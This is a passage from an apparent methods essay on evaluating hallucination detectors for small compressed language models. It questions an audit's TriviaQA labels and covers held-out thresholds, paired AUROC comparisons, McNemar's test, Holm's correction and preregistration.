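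Comparing accuracy with published scores is a useful check, but here it does not clearly show that the labels are wrong. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 59.9% on TruthfulQA for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the same model before compression. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 39% or 59% on multiple-choice versions, depending on the scoring method. GPT-4o judged 60% of its free-form answers truthful, but only about 17% were both truthful and informative by the paper's combined measure. A figure near 60% can therefore be normal or far too high, depending on what it measures.

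Labels as bad as the audit suggests would not fully explain the AUROCs either. Suppose the models were really 30% accurate but 60% accurate according to the labels, because half of the answers labelled correct were wrong. If those errors were random, they would lower a true AUROC of 0.85 to 0.675 by the formula for label noise, still well above 0.59. Either the labelling errors were related to the detectors' scores, or the detectors were weaker on these questions.

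The second explanation is plausible, since models tend to repeat misconceptions consistently. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports near-chance AUROCs of 0.53 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for SelfCheckGPT on a different kind of error, where a model knows the relevant facts about two scientists but answers a question about the pair wrongly. A checker that could read the scientists' profiles reached 0.99 on the same answers, so faulty labels do not explain the low scores.

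The TriviaQA accuracies, on which the audit's main result rests, fare much worse in the same check:

| Model | Audit | Published accuracy without search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.5% | 28.8%, 29.4% |

The Llama figure comes from *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), and the Qwen figures come from *Search-R1* (2025) and *R²-Searcher* (2026). A model with 29% accuracy would get about 58 of 200 questions right, give or take 6, so bad luck with the questions cannot explain 12 or 5.

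Compression is an unlikely cause. According to *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024), Llama-3.1 models keep about 99% of their accuracy with 4-bit weights. The Llama models have at least 8 billion parameters and use a different compression method, so the audit's models may have lost more accuracy, but they probably did not lose four-fifths of their correct answers.

The labelling rule is a more likely cause. It requires an answer to match the reference exactly, ignoring details such as capitals and punctuation, or to share enough words with it. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) notes that exact matching also tests whether a model answers in the expected style. A correct answer written as a full sentence fails the exact match, and its word overlap with a short reference is low, a problem that ROUGE-L also has. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025),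 which tested models from the same two families on TriviaQA, limited answers to five tokens to control their format.

If Llama really got 59 questions right, then 47 of the 188 answers labelled wrong were correct. The 12 labelled correct would be mostly those in the expected short form. Word overlap between samples may well be higher for short answers than for full sentences, so the baseline's good result could partly reflect the form of the answers. Mittal and Mittal released their scores for each answer and plan to relabel the answers with a language model as judge, which would show how much the baseline's result depends on the original labels.

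### Safeguards

A detector's threshold should be chosen on data separate from the test data. Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026) did this in *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* with VidHalLoc, a benchmark that pairs a true statement about a video with a false one. They chose each detector's threshold on 100 pairs, then tested the detector at that threshold on 800 others. A detector got a pair right only if it accepted the true statement and rejected the false one.

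| Detector | Pairs right, data used to set the threshold | Pairs right, test data |
|---|---|---|
| EMScore | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| PAC-S | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| Owl-Con | 38.0% | 33.1% |
| FIFA | 36.0% | 34.6% |

All four did worse on the test data, as we would expect if the thresholds partly fitted the first 100 pairs. With so few pairs, some of the drop could also be due to chance. The same precaution applies to any other choice, such as which layer's activations to use.

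**Compare detectors on the same answers.** Two detectors tested on the same answers tend to benefit from the same lucky cases, and much of this luck cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. If the scores have standard errors SE₁ and SE₂ and a correlation of r, then

SE² of the difference = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂.

*EventGPT* (2026), which compares models that predict the behaviour of bank customers, reports standard errors of about 0.006 for each AUROC and 0.005 for the difference. If the models had been tested on separate customers, the standard error of the difference would have been about 0.0085. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.65 between the AUROC estimates.

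Testing two hallucination detectors on the same answers can greatly reduce the number of answers needed to compare them. Suppose their true AUROCs are 0.85 and 0.80, and an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each detector gets its own set of answers, each set needs about 540 wrong and 540 correct answers. If both score the same set and the correlation between their AUROC estimates is 0.65, about 190 of each are enough. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) lists this correlation among the things researchers must consider when planning a study.

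McNemar's test compares two yes-or-no detectors using only the answers on which they disagree. If one detector catches 15 hallucinations that the other misses, and the other catches 5 that the first misses, they disagree on 20 answers. The test calculates how often 20 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven, which is about 4% of the time.

Five sampled answers to each of 40 questions do not count as 200 independent cases, because an easy question yields several correct answers. *EventGPT* includes a simulation with 12 related records per customer, in which treating the records as independent gave a standard error of 0.0102 instead of 0.0129. Chen, Mahmood and Dras had 800 test pairs from only 436 videos, so they calculated their intervals by resampling whole videos. An evaluator of hallucination detectors can resample whole questions in the same way.

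**Significance tests should account for the number of comparisons.** Four detectors form six pairs, so testing each pair on two models gives 12 comparisons. If no detector were better than another and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. Holm's correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first that is not below its threshold. The p-value of 4% in the McNemar example would not pass if it were the smallest of the 12, because its threshold would be about 0.4%.

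Vankadaru and colleagues tried to reduce hallucinations by changing the models' activations, and compared the results using McNemar's test with Holm's correction. None of their 16 comparisons was significant. They warn that several comparisons had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, too few to rule out an effect.

Researchers should preregister their predictions and analysis, recording them before they see the results, so that they cannot choose whichever analysis looks best. The prediction must also be one that weak data could not confirm. Mittal and Mittal predicted that the AUROC of word overlap would fall within the confidence interval of semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT on at least half of the models. It did so on both models, but a less precise experiment would have been more likely to confirm the prediction, because its intervals would have been wider.

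A stricter prediction would be that word overlap is at most 0.05 worse than semantic entropy. This would be confirmed only if the whole interval for the difference were above −0.05. On Qwen, again assuming a correlation of 0.65, the interval is about −0.10 to 0.06, so the prediction would not be confirmed.

Researchers can also set a standard for the labels in advance. *MAM-AI* did this for a language model that was going to label hallucinations. The model failed because it counted refusals and omissions as hallucinations, so the developers replaced it.

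**Papers should state the base accuracy and both class counts.** Readers need these numbers to judge the precision of an AUROC and to notice implausible labels, as in the audit. Counts for each dataset can also show whether a detector could score well just by recognizing which dataset a question came from. Vankadaru and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.77 for their classifier on PMC-LLaMA-7B, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 0.77, apparently with four datasets pooled. But the model hallucinated in 75% of its answers on one dataset and 7% on another. Based on their counts, a score that only identifies the dataset would have an AUROC of 0.76. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, such a score would reach 0.67, while their classifier reached 0.86. The classifier clearly improves on dataset identity alone for Llama, but may improve on it very little for PMC-LLaMA. The narrow confidence interval doesn't rule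 this out, because it accounts only for sampling error.

### What small studies are good for

A small study can refute a universal claim, because one well-measured exception is enough. For example, the result on the questions about scientists refutes any claim that semantic entropy detects every kind of hallucination. If relabelling confirms the audit's results on Qwen, they will also refute the claim that these detectors are useless on small compressed models.

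A small study can also justify a larger one. The audit took about six hours on a single graphics processor on Google's Colab service. In that time, a team can find faults in its labels, estimate how strongly the detectors' scores are correlated, and calculate how many questions the main test needs. A model with 6% accuracy would need about 1,700 questions to produce 100 correct answers, and one with 2.5% accuracy would need 4,000.

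A small study is less useful for estimating the size of an effect. If the standard error of a difference is 0.06, only differences above about 0.12 count as significant. When the true difference is 0.05, every significant result in the right direction is more than twice the true size. A team that pursues only its significant results should expect smaller effects in the larger test.

For the audit's best result on Llama, a claim that stays within the evidence could read:

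On 200 TriviaQA questions, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave 12 answers that matched the reference and 188 that did not. A word-overlap score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.84 (95% interval 0.75–0.91). We found no reliable difference between this score and three other detectors. Our labels probably count many correct answers as wrong, and we have not tested the score at a fixed threshold.
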